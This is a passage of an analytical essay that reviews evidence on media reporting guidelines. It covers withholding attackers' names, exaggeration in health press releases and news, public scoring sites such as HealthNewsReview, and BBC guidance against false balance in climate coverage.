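The main objection to withholding names is that the public needs to know who carried out an attack, who knew about it and what could have stopped it. Poynter (2013) gives the example of the 2007 Virginia Tech shooting, after which extensive reporting on the killer helped expose flaws in Virginia's mental health system and led to reforms. Lankford and Madfis can reply that reporters could publish such an investigation without the killer's name. That is true of most of the story, but publishing the name can prompt people who knew the killer to come forward, and can end rumours that an innocent person did it.

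The New Zealand court did not suppress the killer's name, and Ellis explains that journalists used it when reporting his court appearances because omitting it would have amounted to suppression by other means. In other coverage, they used it as little as possible. iMediaEthics' *Why Guardian named the New Zealand mosque shooter* reports that the Guardian also withheld the killer's video and manifesto but continued to name him despite complaints from readers.

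Withholding an attacker's ideas is harder to justify. Baumgartner and colleagues counted describing the Christchurch killer's ideology as a breach, but they acknowledge that it seems important to tell readers he acted out of white supremacy and hatred of Muslims. *'Curly-Haired Kid to Killer'* criticises Australian newspapers for saying too little about those causes and too much about his unhappy childhood. A newspaper that covered the killer's family history instead of his ideology would follow one of the rules but leave readers with a worse understanding of the attack.

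A narrower rule against printing the unusual phrases extremists coin, or naming the forums where attackers post, would avoid much of this conflict. Extremists coin these phrases because almost nothing else on the internet contains them, so anyone who searches for one finds extremist material. Journalists can leave out both and still explain that an attacker was a white supremacist. Readers then learn the motive, though they have to trust the journalist's summary.

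Editors also have to apply any rule consistently. Poynter notes that news organisations prominently named the couple who attacked an office party in San Bernardino, on the grounds that the attack was terrorism, even though terrorists want notoriety too. If newsrooms publish the names of Muslim attackers because they consider them terrorists, but leave other killers anonymous, a rule meant to deny killers fame could add to hostility towards Muslims.

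Once the police have caught the killer, readers usually lose little if a news story leaves out the name, so an editor can reasonably omit it on uncertain evidence. Readers lose much more if the story also leaves out the motive, and the studies of coverage and later attacks don't show that omitting the motive would save lives.

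## Health news: cautious press releases and public scoring of stories

Guidelines on suicide and terrorism mostly advise journalists to leave details out, whereas advice on health news is to include details such as the size of a study, the harms of a treatment or a warning that a correlation may not be causal. People have also tried to make press releases more cautious and to score published stories publicly. News stories follow the wording of press releases closely, and caution doesn't seem to reduce coverage much. The evidence that public scoring works is much weaker. The clearest results show that readers expect more of a treatment when a story exaggerates the research behind it.

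### The Science Media Centre's guidelines

The Science Media Centre is a British charity that helps journalists cover science. According to the centre, its head, Fiona Fox, told the Leveson Inquiry into the conduct of the British press that scientists and journalists could quickly agree on the basics of good science reporting, and the inquiry challenged the centre to prove it. The centre responded with *10 best practice guidelines for reporting science & health stories* (2012), which reporters, editors and sub-editors helped to write. Lord Justice Leveson praised the guidelines in the inquiry's final report and said that any new press regulator should bear them in mind.

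Under the guidelines, reporters should give the source of a story, the size and type of the study, and the stage the research has reached. If a story reports a link between two things, it should indicate whether there is evidence that one causes the other. It should also give absolute risks. For example, if cupcakes double the risk of a cancer, the story should give the risk of that cancer with and without cupcakes. Headlines should not mislead. The document is "not intended as a prescriptive checklist", and it allows for short articles that can't cover every point.

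There seems to be no published evaluation of whether newsrooms follow these guidelines. The closest is a small survey by Yip, Namah and colleagues (2018), *It must be true … I read it in the tabloids*. They checked the front pages of six British newspapers for a month in 2017 and found 14 headlines making claims about treatments, diet or lifestyle. They judged that nine exaggerated the evidence and four were false. For example, the Daily Mirror reported that statins halve the risk of breast cancer, based on a conference abstract that did not mention statins. None of the 14 articles gave its source, although doing so is the first recommendation in the guidelines.

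Eleven of the 14 headlines came from the Daily Express, so the survey is largely about one newspaper. Yip and colleagues conclude that two decades of appeals to the press have changed little, but they have no figures from before 2012, so they can't show whether headlines used to be worse.

### Exaggeration in university press releases

Some of the exaggeration in health news is already in the press release. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) examined 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the journal articles behind them and 668 resulting news stories. They counted a press release or news story as exaggerated if it made a stronger claim than the journal article. For instance, if a paper reported that people who drink more wine have more cancer,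 a release saying that wine causes cancer counted as exaggerated.

They looked for three kinds of exaggeration. Among the press releases relevant to each kind, 40% gave more direct or explicit advice than the paper did, 33% made a stronger causal claim about a correlation, and 36% made a study of animals or cells sound more relevant to humans.

Five years later, largely the same group repeated the study in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019). They used 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015, from the same 20 universities, and this time two people coded everything. The table gives the share of news stories that exaggerated.

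| Type of exaggeration | 2011: release exaggerated | 2011: release did not | 2014–15: release exaggerated | 2014–15: release did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 58% | 17% | 49% | 60% |
| Causal claims from correlations | 81% | 18% | 82% | 16% |
| Claims about humans from non-human studies | 86% | 10% | 72% | 9% |

The results for causal claims and for non-human studies are almost the same in both periods. The link for advice disappeared, probably because exaggerated advice is hard to define. For example, a press release about the benefits of chocolate might include a reminder not to eat too much. The paper did not give that advice, but few people would call the reminder hype.

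Sumner and colleagues report that 81% of news stories made an exaggerated causal claim when the press release contained one, compared with 18% when it didn't. The first share is 4.5 times the second, but the odds are about 20 times as high. Odds are the share of stories that exaggerate divided by the share that don't, which gives 4.3 for the first group and 0.22 for the second.

These figures suggest how much exaggeration more cautious press releases could prevent. About 105 of the 261 stories on correlational studies in 2011 exaggerated a causal claim, and about 75 of those followed a release that had done the same. If the wording of releases influenced the stories, and every release had been as cautious as its paper, the number of exaggerated stories would have fallen from about 105 to 47, since journalists would still have added some exaggeration of their own.

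Journal articles also exaggerate, but these comparisons can't detect that because they use the article as the standard. In *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, Yavchitz and colleagues followed 41 clinical trials from paper to news. The abstracts of 17 papers made the results look better than they were, and the press releases for 16 of those papers did too. Of the other 24 press releases, only three did. Sumner's group assigns scientists most of the responsibility for exaggeration because they approve most university press releases. Much AI coverage also starts from an announcement, though often a company's.

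Other studies have also found exaggeration. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) examined press releases from scientific and medical journals in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*. *Causal interpretation of correlational studies*, a German paper that summarises their results, reports that 21% of these releases exaggerated a causal claim, a smaller share than for university releases, and that news stories again tended to exaggerate when the release did. *Discordance in causal terminology between scientific papers and subsequent press releases* (2026) adapted the British coding to compare 61 press releases on chronic traumatic encephalopathy, a brain disease, with the abstracts of the papers they announced.

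### A randomised trial of press release wording

A correlation between press releases and news doesn't prove that changing the releases would change the news, because some studies may lead everyone who writes about them to exaggerate. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, therefore ran a randomised trial with nine British press offices at journals, universities and research funders. The offices sent the researchers their health-related releases shortly before issuing them, and the researchers randomly assigned each of 312 releases to one of four groups.

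For one group of press releases, the researchers suggested changes to make the headline and main claims match the evidence. A release about a correlational study would say that wine "may" increase cancer risk or "is associated with" it, while one about an experiment could say that wine increases the risk. For a second group, they proposed stating whether the study could establish cause and effect. This was a caveat for correlational studies, and for experiments it explained that the design was a good test of causation. A third group got both kinds of suggestion. The control group got a trivial suggestion, such as replacing "beverage" with "drink". Press officers could accept, edit or reject any suggestion.

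The researchers then collected 2,257 news items. Two people coded every item without knowing which group its press release belonged to. The table shows the results by the group to which each release was randomly assigned, regardless of the wording eventually sent out.

| Group | Press releases | News headlines in line with evidence | News main claims in line with evidence | News with a causality statement | Releases that got news coverage |
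|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 89 | 52% | 59% | 8% | 54% |
| Claims aligned | 64 | 49% | 59% | 12% | 60% |
| Statement added | 79 | 52% | 62% | 16% | 57% |
| Both | 80 | 62% | 65% | 14% | 50% |

In the two groups with aligned claims combined, 56% of news headlines matched the evidence, compared with 52% in the other two groups. This difference is statistically significant, but the difference for main claims (62% against 60%) is not. Causality statements were more common in the groups meant to get one than in the others (15% against 10%), but this difference is not significant either.

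Even the result for headlines is uncertain. Headlines were better only in the group that got both changes, not in the group that got aligned claims alone. The reported margins of error for headlines are also surprisingly small. The 95% interval is 53% to 58% for the headline figure of 56%, but 55% to 69% for the main-claim figure of 62%, even though the researchers could usually classify more main claims than headlines. If the headline figures were as uncertain as the main-claim figures, a difference of four points could easily be due to chance.

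Comparing press releases by the wording they carried when issued gives very different results. News headlines matched the evidence in 60% of stories when the release's headline did, and in 32% when it did not. For main claims, the figures were 67% and 39%. A causality statement appeared in 20% of stories when the release had one, and in under 1% when it did not.

### Why the two analyses differ

The researchers' suggestions could change the news only by changing the press releases, and most releases did not change. Of the 144 releases assigned to have their claims aligned, 55 were already aligned, 30 made no causal claim, and press officers rejected the suggestions for another 24. The trial changed the claims in the remaining 35, about a quarter. Most releases in the other groups were cautious without any help.

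As a result, the releases journalists received barely differed between groups. Main claims matched the evidence in 91% of the final releases in the groups with aligned claims and 82% in the others. The gap was wider for causality statements, at 40% and 17%. If adding a statement to a release raises the share of stories with one from 1% to 20%, a 23-point gap between releases should produce a gap of about four points in the news (0.23 × 19). The actual gap in the trial was five points. The same calculation for main claims gives an expected gap of 2.5 points, and the actual gap was two.

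The randomised results are therefore roughly what we would expect if the wording of a press release changes the news. They are also compatible with no effect, because the trial was too small to detect differences of this size reliably. Comparing releases by their published wording gives more statistical power but loses the benefit of random allocation. For example, a press officer might accept a caveat because the paper stresses it, and a careful journalist who reads the paper might include that caveat whatever the release said.

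That explanation doesn't fit causality statements well. If journalists were finding these statements in the papers, some would have appeared in stories based on press releases that lacked them, but almost none did. The explanation is harder to rule out for headlines and main claims, which journalists often phrase cautiously on their own.

Adams and colleagues think the trial may have made the control group more cautious, because press officers knew someone would check their drafts. In 2014 and 2015, fewer than 10% of these offices' releases about observational studies had an explicit caveat about causation. During the trial, over 30% of drafts had one before the researchers suggested any changes. The offices that volunteered may also have been improving already. The 2019 German study of suicide reporting had a similar problem, because its untrained newsrooms had also been invited to the training.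 Assigning whole press offices to either the trial or a later start would have separated the groups more clearly, but it would have required many more than nine offices.

### Whether caution costs coverage

Press officers have little reason to follow this advice if journalists ignore cautious releases. Neither British observational study found a significant link between exaggeration and news coverage. In 2011, for example, 57% of releases with exaggerated causal claims led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others.

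But exaggerated releases got coverage slightly more often in all six comparisons in the two studies, by between one and twelve percentage points. The weighted average is about seven points, with an interval from roughly zero to 14 if the comparisons are treated as independent. They aren't quite independent, because some releases appear in more than one. A Dutch study of 129 releases, which Bratton and colleagues describe as the most direct replication by outside researchers, found that exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage (interval 1.02 to 2.04). These results make "no evidence of a benefit" too strong a summary, though they don't prove that exaggeration attracts journalists, because universities may exaggerate most when a study is already interesting.

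In the trial, 55% of releases got coverage whether or not the researchers had tried to align their claims. This is limited evidence that alignment doesn't reduce coverage, because the interval includes a fall from 55% to about 46%, and the groups' final wording differed so little that a real drop would have been hard to detect. Comparing releases by their published wording is more informative, and on that measure 58% of aligned releases got coverage, against 60% of unaligned ones. Releases with a causality statement got more coverage than those without (66% against 52%), perhaps because press officers take more care over studies they expect to attract attention.

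An experiment by Bott and colleagues, summarised by Bratton and colleagues, provides the best evidence that journalists don't avoid cautious press releases. Trainee journalists judged the newsworthiness of press releases that were identical except for the strength of the causal claim and the presence of a caveat. Neither noticeably affected which stories they chose. The trainees said they cared most about the appeal of the topic and the size of the audience. However, they didn't have to persuade an editor or compete with a rival newspaper's stronger headline.

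### Changes at press offices since 2014

The first British study attracted wide attention when the *BMJ* published it in December 2014, and its researchers later checked whether press offices had responded. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) compared releases from the first six months of 2014 and 2015. The researchers used a stricter definition of overstatement than before, because readers do not consistently see "linked to" as weaker than "might cause". The share of releases that overstated a causal claim fell from 28% to 13%.

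This before-and-after study covers only 98 press releases, so the fall amounts to about seven releases. A similar analysis put the share of overstated releases at 19% in 2011, which suggests that 2014 may have been an unusually bad year. The share of overstated news stories fell from 30% to 20%, a change that could be due to chance. Bratton and colleagues point out that the change in news stories should be smaller than the change in releases. If 70% of stories overstate after an overstated release and 15% after other releases, the fall in releases would reduce the share of overstated stories from about 30% to 22%.

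A formal commitment may have reduced exaggeration more than publicity did. From May 2014, most of the universities in the sample signed the Concordat on Openness on Animal Research, which commits them to mention animal research in relevant press releases. In 2011, 36% of releases on non-human studies exaggerated their relevance to humans, compared with 21% in 2014 and 2015. Researchers and press officers told the Cardiff group that they had sometimes left out the animals to avoid identifying the laboratories. The concordat addressed that motive directly, which a general appeal for accuracy would not have done.

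The Science Media Centre has tried a lighter measure, asking press offices to put three labels at the top of a release. According to the Academy of Medical Sciences' *Communicating medical science*, the labels show whether the research is peer-reviewed, what type of study it is, and whether it involved cells, animals or humans. Around 40 institutions took up the system. Lethbridge's *The labelling system for medical research press releases* reports a survey of 29 press officers who used it. Most said it made little or no difference to their work, and 17% said it had, or might have, changed the language they used. Because the scheme is voluntary, it may mostly attract offices that already write cautious releases, as one press officer said theirs always had.

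*Press release guide for genomic research and medicine* (2026) describes a guide that Japanese researchers developed with members of the public. It cites the British studies as evidence that better releases could reduce misleading news. But the 2019 trial still seems to be the only one that randomized changes to real press releases, and nobody has repeated it with press offices that weren't already cautious.

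### Media Doctor Australia

Scoring published stories is a way to influence journalists directly. In 2004, researchers and clinicians in Australia launched Media Doctor, a website that rated news about drugs, tests, surgery and other treatments. Two reviewers independently marked each story as satisfactory or unsatisfactory on ten criteria, and the site published the result as a rating of one to five stars with comments. Journalists and their employers got an email when a review appeared. The site also published running scores for each major outlet, so editors could compare their outlet with its rivals.

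*Media Reporting of Health Interventions* (Wilson, Bonevski and colleagues, 2009) analysed the first 1,230 reviews and split them at December 2005 into two groups of similar size.

| Criterion: the story | Satisfactory, earlier stories | Satisfactory, later stories |
|---|---|---|
| did not exaggerate a disease to promote a treatment | 88% | 89% |
| reported how new the treatment was | 81% | 83% |
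| went beyond the press release | 73% | 70% |
| said whether the treatment was available | 53% | 56% |
| described the alternatives | 44% | 51% |
| consulted independent experts | 38% | 39% |
| reported the evidence | 38% | 37% |
| quantified the benefits | 29% | 36% |
| reported the costs | 27% | 36% |
| described the harms | 13% | 18% |

Wilson and colleagues report significant improvements in how stories described alternatives, benefits and harms. Coverage of costs improved more than any of these. The paper does not list that change as significant, but with about 600 stories in each period it is unlikely to be due to chance. The average score for all outlets did not rise significantly. Online news improved by about five percentage points, but time accounted for only 1.5% of the variation in its scores.

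The gains are small, and Media Doctor may not have caused them. Every major outlet received scores, so there was no unscored group for comparison. If feedback worked, one would expect newspapers to improve as well as websites, but newspapers showed no trend.

Television current affairs programmes scored lowest, with their stories meeting 33% of the criteria on average, compared with 58% for broadsheet newspapers. Two programmes promoted a doctor who claimed to cure cancer with microwaves, and a government review found no evidence that the treatment worked. When Media Doctor criticised the coverage, many people responded by asking the site where they could get the treatment.

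Some journalists objected to judging television and newspapers by the same criteria. Others told the researchers that they did not understand the difference between relative and absolute risk, or that their managers wanted only relative figures because they sounded more dramatic. Low scores might help reporters who don't understand the difference, but they give these managers no reason to stop asking for dramatic figures.

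### HealthNewsReview

Gary Schwitzer, a former head of medical news at CNN, brought the Australian method to the United States in 2006 with HealthNewsReview. It used the same ten criteria, usually with three reviewers per story, and rated more than 2,600 stories before it closed. According to Nieman Lab, fewer than a third of the stories adequately discussed costs, and fewer than 40% adequately discussed harms or the quality of the evidence. Vox had the highest average rating, 4.46 stars over 26 reviews, and Fox News had the lowest, 2.13 stars over 40 reviews.

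American coverage appears to have improved much more than Australian coverage. The University of Florida's *Health Journalism Exhibits Both Improvement and Decline in Quality* describes how Kim Walsh-Childers, Schwitzer and colleagues analyzed nearly 2,000 reviews. On average, stories reviewed before 2010 met slightly under half of the criteria, and those from 2010 to 2013 met almost 70%.

Much of that improvement came from a change in what the site reviewed. HealthNewsReview stopped routinely rating television news in 2009, and television stories had been among the worst. When the researchers excluded television from both periods, the drop in stories that exaggerated a disease was the only one of the six improvements that remained significant. Stories did not get better at quantifying harms, and they got worse at establishing whether a treatment was new.

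Schwitzer stopped scoring television stories because the scores had no effect there. iMediaEthics' *On The Media Talks to HealthNewsReview About Why They Quit Rating TV* reports that HealthNewsReview had reviewed 228 network segments in three and a half years without seeing an improvement. This is fairly good evidence that publishing bad scores is not enough to change a newsroom that has no interest in them.

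Journalists who already cared about the criteria used them. Undark's *With Funding Scarce, HealthNewsReview.org Hurtles Toward Closure* (2018) quotes a Vox health reporter who said that colleagues "really took those reviews to heart". Ivan Oransky, then president of the Association of Health Care Journalists, handed out the checklist at Reuters and taught with it at New York University. But Maggie Fox of NBC News called the site "mean-spirited" and complained that it did not ask journalists for comment before criticising them. She also thought the criteria demanded more detail than many stories had room for. Journalists in Kentucky had also objected to prescriptive advice on reporting suicide.

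The scores are only moderately reliable. According to *Automatic Identification of Information Quality Metrics in Health News Stories*, two reviewers who rated the same 30 stories before the launch agreed on 74% of the individual judgements. That is good enough to compare large groups of stories, but a reporter could reasonably dispute a single rating.

### After the scoring stopped

HealthNewsReview cost about $850,000 a year and depended on foundation grants. Its main funder did not renew its support, Schwitzer refused money from the health industry, and the site stopped publishing reviews in December 2018. Schwitzer told Nieman Lab that insisting on three reviewers per story had "probably" doomed the site. It went offline in late 2022, according to Consilium Scientific's *Gary Schwitzer*. Media Doctor Australia has also closed.

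If public scores were keeping standards up, coverage should have got worse after the closures. But the people measuring its quality were also the ones trying to improve it, so the measurements ended too. Researchers have since used HealthNewsReview's archive to develop software that rates health stories automatically, including the system in *Visualizing the Interpretation of a Criteria-Driven System That Automatically Evaluates the Quality*. Software would remove most of the cost, but editors could ignore its scores as easily as they ignored Schwitzer's.

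Health news still leaves out much of the information both projects asked for. *Quality of information in news media reports about the effects of health* (Oxman, Larun and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 44 studies from various countries and estimated that 18% of stories adequately covered costs, 40% covered harms and 17% gave absolute effects. These averages combine studies with very different results and methods. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (2026) also concludes that a substantial share of stories do not quantify benefits and harms.

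### What exaggerated stories do to readers

In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019) tested whether better stories change what readers believe. They took 30 real news stories about drug treatments, all of which misrepresented the research in the treatment's favour, and rewrote each one without the spin, adding cautions where there were none. They then randomly assigned 900 members of an American online community for patients and carers to read one story each, in either the original or the rewritten version. Readers rated how likely the treatment was to help patients, from 0 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely).

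| Research behind the story (300 readers each) | With spin | Without spin | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or laboratory study | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) |
| Early trial in patients, not randomised | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) |
| Later randomised trial | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |

These are large effects for a single news story, between about two-thirds and nine-tenths of a standard deviation. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* reports that an earlier trial gave cancer researchers abstracts with and without spin and found a difference of only 0.71 points. Experts may be harder to mislead, and an abstract gives them the numbers they need to check a claim.

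The rewritten stories still left readers too hopeful. Those about animal and laboratory studies carried a standard caution that fewer than 1% of drugs tested at that stage are ever approved for patients. Yet their readers rated the chance of benefit at 5.8 out of 10, the same as for treatments already tested in people. They may have read the scale as a measure of how promising a treatment sounded, not as a probability.

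The trials probably show close to the largest effect that better wording could have. When several outlets had covered the same study, the researchers chose the story with the most spin. They also changed the headline, removed misleading language and added warnings together, so we can't tell which change mattered. Only about 1% of the 80,763 people they invited finished the task, and most of those were women over 50. Two of the researchers, Schwitzer and Oransky, had long campaigned against this kind of reporting, but random allocation and a fixed scale left little room for that to affect the results.

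Nobody in these trials had to make a treatment decision. Boutron and colleagues cite British data showing that patients became more likely to stop taking statins, which lower cholesterol, after the media covered a controversy about the drugs. One estimate is that this could have caused 2,000 extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events, but other researchers have questioned that figure.

The effect on the average reader also depends on how many stories change. The fall in overstated press releases between 2014 and 2015 should reduce overstated news by about eight percentage points. If every corrected story lowered its readers' rating of a treatment by two points on the ten-point scale, the average across all readers would fall by 0.16 points. The real drop would probably be smaller, because press officers changed only their causal claims, while Boutron's group removed every kind of spin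 they could find.

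## Climate reporting: the BBC's guidance on false balance and the Guardian's change of terms

Climate journalists created false balance when they gave people who deny human-caused warming the same standing as the scientists who had established it. The BBC issued guidance against false balance in 2018, when it was already uncommon in major English-language newspapers. Experiments suggest that false balance makes readers underestimate how much experts agree, and that plainly stating the consensus raises their estimates but may not fully cancel the effect. In 2019 the Guardian adopted a rule preferring "climate emergency" to "climate change", but experiments have found little benefit from the stronger terms.

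### From the Jones review to the 2018 guidance

The advice goes back to the BBC Trust's *Review of impartiality and accuracy of the BBC’s coverage of science* (2011). The Trust, which then governed the BBC, had commissioned an assessment from the geneticist Steve Jones. According to Imperial College London's *BBC science coverage* (2011), graduates of the college's science communication courses went through about 9,000 items of BBC news and factual programming for the review.

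Jones thought most of the coverage was very good, but called its treatment of climate change a "microcosm of false balance". Jones wanted the BBC to give views "due weight", which meant telling audiences where scientific opinion lay while still covering real scientific disagreement. BBC managers accepted the recommendations.

In 2012 the BBC Trust praised "significant progress". The BBC had appointed a science editor, set up a forum to oversee science coverage and begun training editors. The Trust also described a Newsnight item on primate research. The programme's science editor had suggested a discussion between two scientific perspectives instead of the usual "pro" and "anti" guests. In response, Carbon Brief's *A quick audit of ‘due weight’ in the BBC’s coverage* (2012) listed four climate items from that summer and autumn that still used the "pro" and "anti" format. In one, Newsnight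 followed a good report on Arctic sea ice with a debate between a sceptical Conservative MP and the leader of the Green Party. The two guests had apparently come to discuss policy but ended up arguing about the science.

Carbon Brief chose these examples from a much larger output, so they show that the advice had not reached every programme, but not how often programmes ignored it. Ponsford (2014) reported in *‘BBC News sticking two fingers up to management’* that Jones had accused BBC News in March 2014 of failing to act on the review and repeating the same mistakes. That July the BBC Trust again told programme makers to establish where scientific agreement lay and make it clear to audiences.

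In August 2017 Lord Lawson, a former chancellor who chaired a climate-sceptic lobby group, made false claims about climate change on Radio 4's Today programme. In April 2018 the broadcasting regulator, Ofcom, ruled that the programme had broken its rules by "not sufficiently challenging" Lawson, but it did not object to the programme inviting him.

Five months later the BBC sent its journalists a four-page "crib sheet" and invited them to a one-hour training course. Hickman (2018) published the sheet's editorial policy in *BBC issues internal guidance on how to report climate change* and understood it to be the BBC's first formal guidance on the subject. In the covering email, Fran Unsworth, the director of news, cited the summer's heatwaves, a forthcoming report from the UN's climate science panel (the IPCC) and younger audiences' interest in the subject. The email did not mention Ofcom,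 though the timing suggests that a binding rule led the BBC to act after seven years of advice had not.

The BBC admitted in the sheet that "we get coverage of it wrong too often". It told journalists that they did not need a "denier" to balance a debate, just as they would not invite someone to dispute last Saturday's football score. Sceptics could still take part in debates about the speed of future change or about policy, and a knowledgeable interviewer might occasionally question an outright denier. The sheet also told journalists to make guests' affiliations clear. Ed Hawkins, a climate scientist at the University of Reading, called the guidance "long overdue" but wanted a more explicit explanation of what counted as false balance.

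The exceptions make it hard to tell when a programme has broken the guidance. In October 2018 Newsnight invited Myron Ebell, an American climate sceptic, to debate the new IPCC report. The Canary, a left-wing website, quoted the journalist George Monbiot's criticism, "Nothing learnt, nothing remembered". But the BBC's guidance allowed Ebell to appear if the interviewer challenged him properly.

Individual broadcasts like these are an unreliable way to judge the guidance. A proper test would require coding a random sample of BBC interviews from before and after September 2018 for who appeared, what they disputed and whether anyone corrected them.

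### Newspaper coverage up to 2019

Researchers have better long-run figures for newspapers. In 2004 Maxwell and Jules Boykoff reported that coverage in leading American newspapers up to 2002 had diverged from the scientific consensus, and they blamed the habit of balancing one side against the other. Maxwell Boykoff later found that American newspapers still diverged from the consensus in 2003 and 2004, but less so in 2005 and 2006. Three British titles, the Independent, the Times and the Guardian, showed no significant divergence over those four years.

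*Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) extended the count to 17 newspaper sources in Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Two people independently coded each of 4,856 articles, of which 2,662 took some position on the causes of climate change. The figures below combine the yearly results.

| Period | Articles | Humans are the main cause | False balance | Human role denied or negligible |
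|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2009 | 1,019 | 89.6% | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| 2010–2014 | 658 | 85.9% | 8.4% | 5.6% |
| 2015–2019 | 985 | 93.3% | 3.5% | 3.2% |

False balance was therefore fairly rare from the start of the period, six years before the Jones review. It became more common in the early 2010s and then fell by more than half. It was most common in 2010, after hackers released climate scientists' emails from the University of East Anglia and the Copenhagen climate talks ended, and least common in 2015, the year of the Paris Agreement. Events seem to have affected the coverage at least as much as gradual changes in journalists' habits.

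The BBC's guidance can't have caused most of this improvement. Accuracy rose steadily in the United States and Canada after 2012, but showed no clear trend in British newspapers, which the BBC would presumably influence most. When the BBC issued its guidance in 2018, about 95% of that year's relevant newspaper articles already reflected the consensus. The guidance probably followed a change in journalism more than it led one. However, newspaper figures are a poor guide to live interviews, where a guest can make a false claim before anyone checks it.

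Academic criticism may have changed climate coverage more than formal guidance did. In *Climate journalism is broken*, Pielke says the "balance as bias" argument removed dissenting voices from mainstream coverage, and considers this a loss. American coverage improved in the two years after the Boykoffs' paper, but the scientific evidence was also getting stronger, and McAllister and colleagues did not try to identify causes.

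They also coded newspaper articles generously. They counted a New York Times report on a senator's plan to cut emissions as accurate because it took human-caused warming for granted, though it did not discuss the science. The coding also shows little about whose views get attention. McAllister and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Wetts, which found that three American newspapers gave press releases opposing climate action about twice as much coverage as those supporting it.

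Differences between newspapers were much larger than the change over time. The consensus view appeared in 95.0% of relevant articles in the Guardian and Observer, but only 72.5% of those in the Daily Mail and Mail on Sunday. McAllister and colleagues treat the Mail's result as only marginally significant, because their test ignores how many articles each newspaper published. But 58 of the Mail's 80 articles were accurate, compared with 2,339 of 2,582 in the other newspapers, and that gap is much larger than chance would produce.

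Advice against false balance can help a reporter who quotes a climate denier out of a sense of fairness, but it is little use with an editor who wants to publish deniers. It would not have solved the problem at the Mail, where only 8.8% of articles balanced the two sides, while 18.8% denied or played down the human role in climate change. The figures were similar at Canada's National Post. The sample includes letters and editorials, whose writers are not trying to be balanced.

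### How false balance affects readers

In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) ran the most demanding test of false balance. The study gave people the exact distribution of expert opinion, then checked whether two opposing comments could still mislead them. It used films and economics rather than climate change because real panels of experts had already given their views on those subjects.

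In three versions of the film experiment, Americans estimated the overall scores, out of 100, of ten films. Five had won wide praise and five had divided the critics. Koehler showed all participants how many positive, mixed and negative reviews each film had received, and showed some of them extracts from the most positive and most negative reviews as well. The extracts made people distinguish less sharply between the two sets of films, with effects of 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations. The effect was largest when participants had to rate each extract first and so could not skip it.

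These effects were small in practical terms. In the first version, the average estimate for a praised film was 88.4 with the extracts and 90.0 without them. Koehler also excluded people whose scores barely differed between the two groups of films. That difference was the outcome, so if the extracts caused some of those small differences, excluding these people would have hidden part of the effect.

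For the economics experiment, Koehler analysed answers from 393 people. Each saw the results of a poll of leading economists on one question. For example, 93% of the economists agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel-economy standards, and 2% disagreed. Some participants also read one comment from each side. The comments clearly reduced how much agreement participants perceived on questions where economists were nearly unanimous, but hardly changed it where economists were divided. On the near-unanimous questions, the comments also made participants less willing to say there was enough agreement to guide government policy.

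The effect was again modest, accounting for about 3% of the variation in perceived agreement. It was not significant when Koehler asked participants to predict how many of twenty more economists would agree. People may have remembered the numbers correctly but still come away with a general impression of dispute, perhaps because readers don't allow for how a journalist chose the speakers. Koehler cites an earlier experiment in which people who watched an interview with a cruel prison guard judged guards in general more harshly, even when they knew this one was unusual.

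Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, tested the effect of false balance in climate news. They randomly assigned 714 Americans to five groups. Four groups read an invented news article in which mainstream scientists presented their research and contrarian scientists rejected it. Before the article, some people read that 97% of climate scientists agree on human-caused warming, some read an explanation of how the tobacco industry had staged false debates, and some read both. Everyone then estimated how much scientists agreed.

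| What people read | Average estimate of scientific agreement |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.9% |
| Balanced article | 63.5% |
| Explanation of false balance, then article | 70.0% |
| Statement of consensus, then article | 86.1% |
| Both messages, then article | 83.9% |

The article lowered estimates by 5.4 percentage points, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. It had no significant effect on whether people accepted human-caused warming or supported climate policies. Small effects on those beliefs remain possible, because the average moved slightly in the expected direction.

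### Stating the weight of evidence

The usual remedy for false balance is weight-of-evidence reporting, in which a journalist may quote both sides but tells readers how much expert support each one has. In three experiments, Imundo and Rapp (2021, *When fairness is flawed*) found that contrarian views made people perceive less consensus on climate change, even when presented alongside a mainstream view and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. This effect disappeared when people then read a statement about the weight of evidence, and some beliefs became more accurate than before.

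This finding and Koehler's, that participants who knew the exact numbers were still misled, can both be true because the experiments made different comparisons. Imundo and Rapp tested whether people who had read a contrarian did better with a statement of the consensus than without one. Koehler tested whether people who already knew the level of consensus did worse after reading two opposing comments. A statement of the consensus can raise readers' estimates by more than the contrarian lowers them, and the estimates can still end up lower than they would have been with the statement alone.

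In Cook's study, people who read the consensus statement and then the balanced article estimated the scientific consensus at 86.1% on average, compared with 68.9% for those who read nothing. But no group read only the statement, so the study can't establish whether the statement fully offset the article's effect. If such a group had averaged 90%, the article would still have lowered the average by about four points.

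How expert opinion is presented also matters. Koehler describes an experiment on the discredited link between vaccines and autism, in which figures on expert opinion did more to protect readers' beliefs when a photograph of one or more mainstream scientists accompanied them. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) tested whether inviting more scientists than deniers also helps, using 887 people and mock television debates about vaccination against an invented disease. Five scientific advocates against one denier worked no better than three against three, but warning viewers about false balance beforehand did reduce the deniers' influence.

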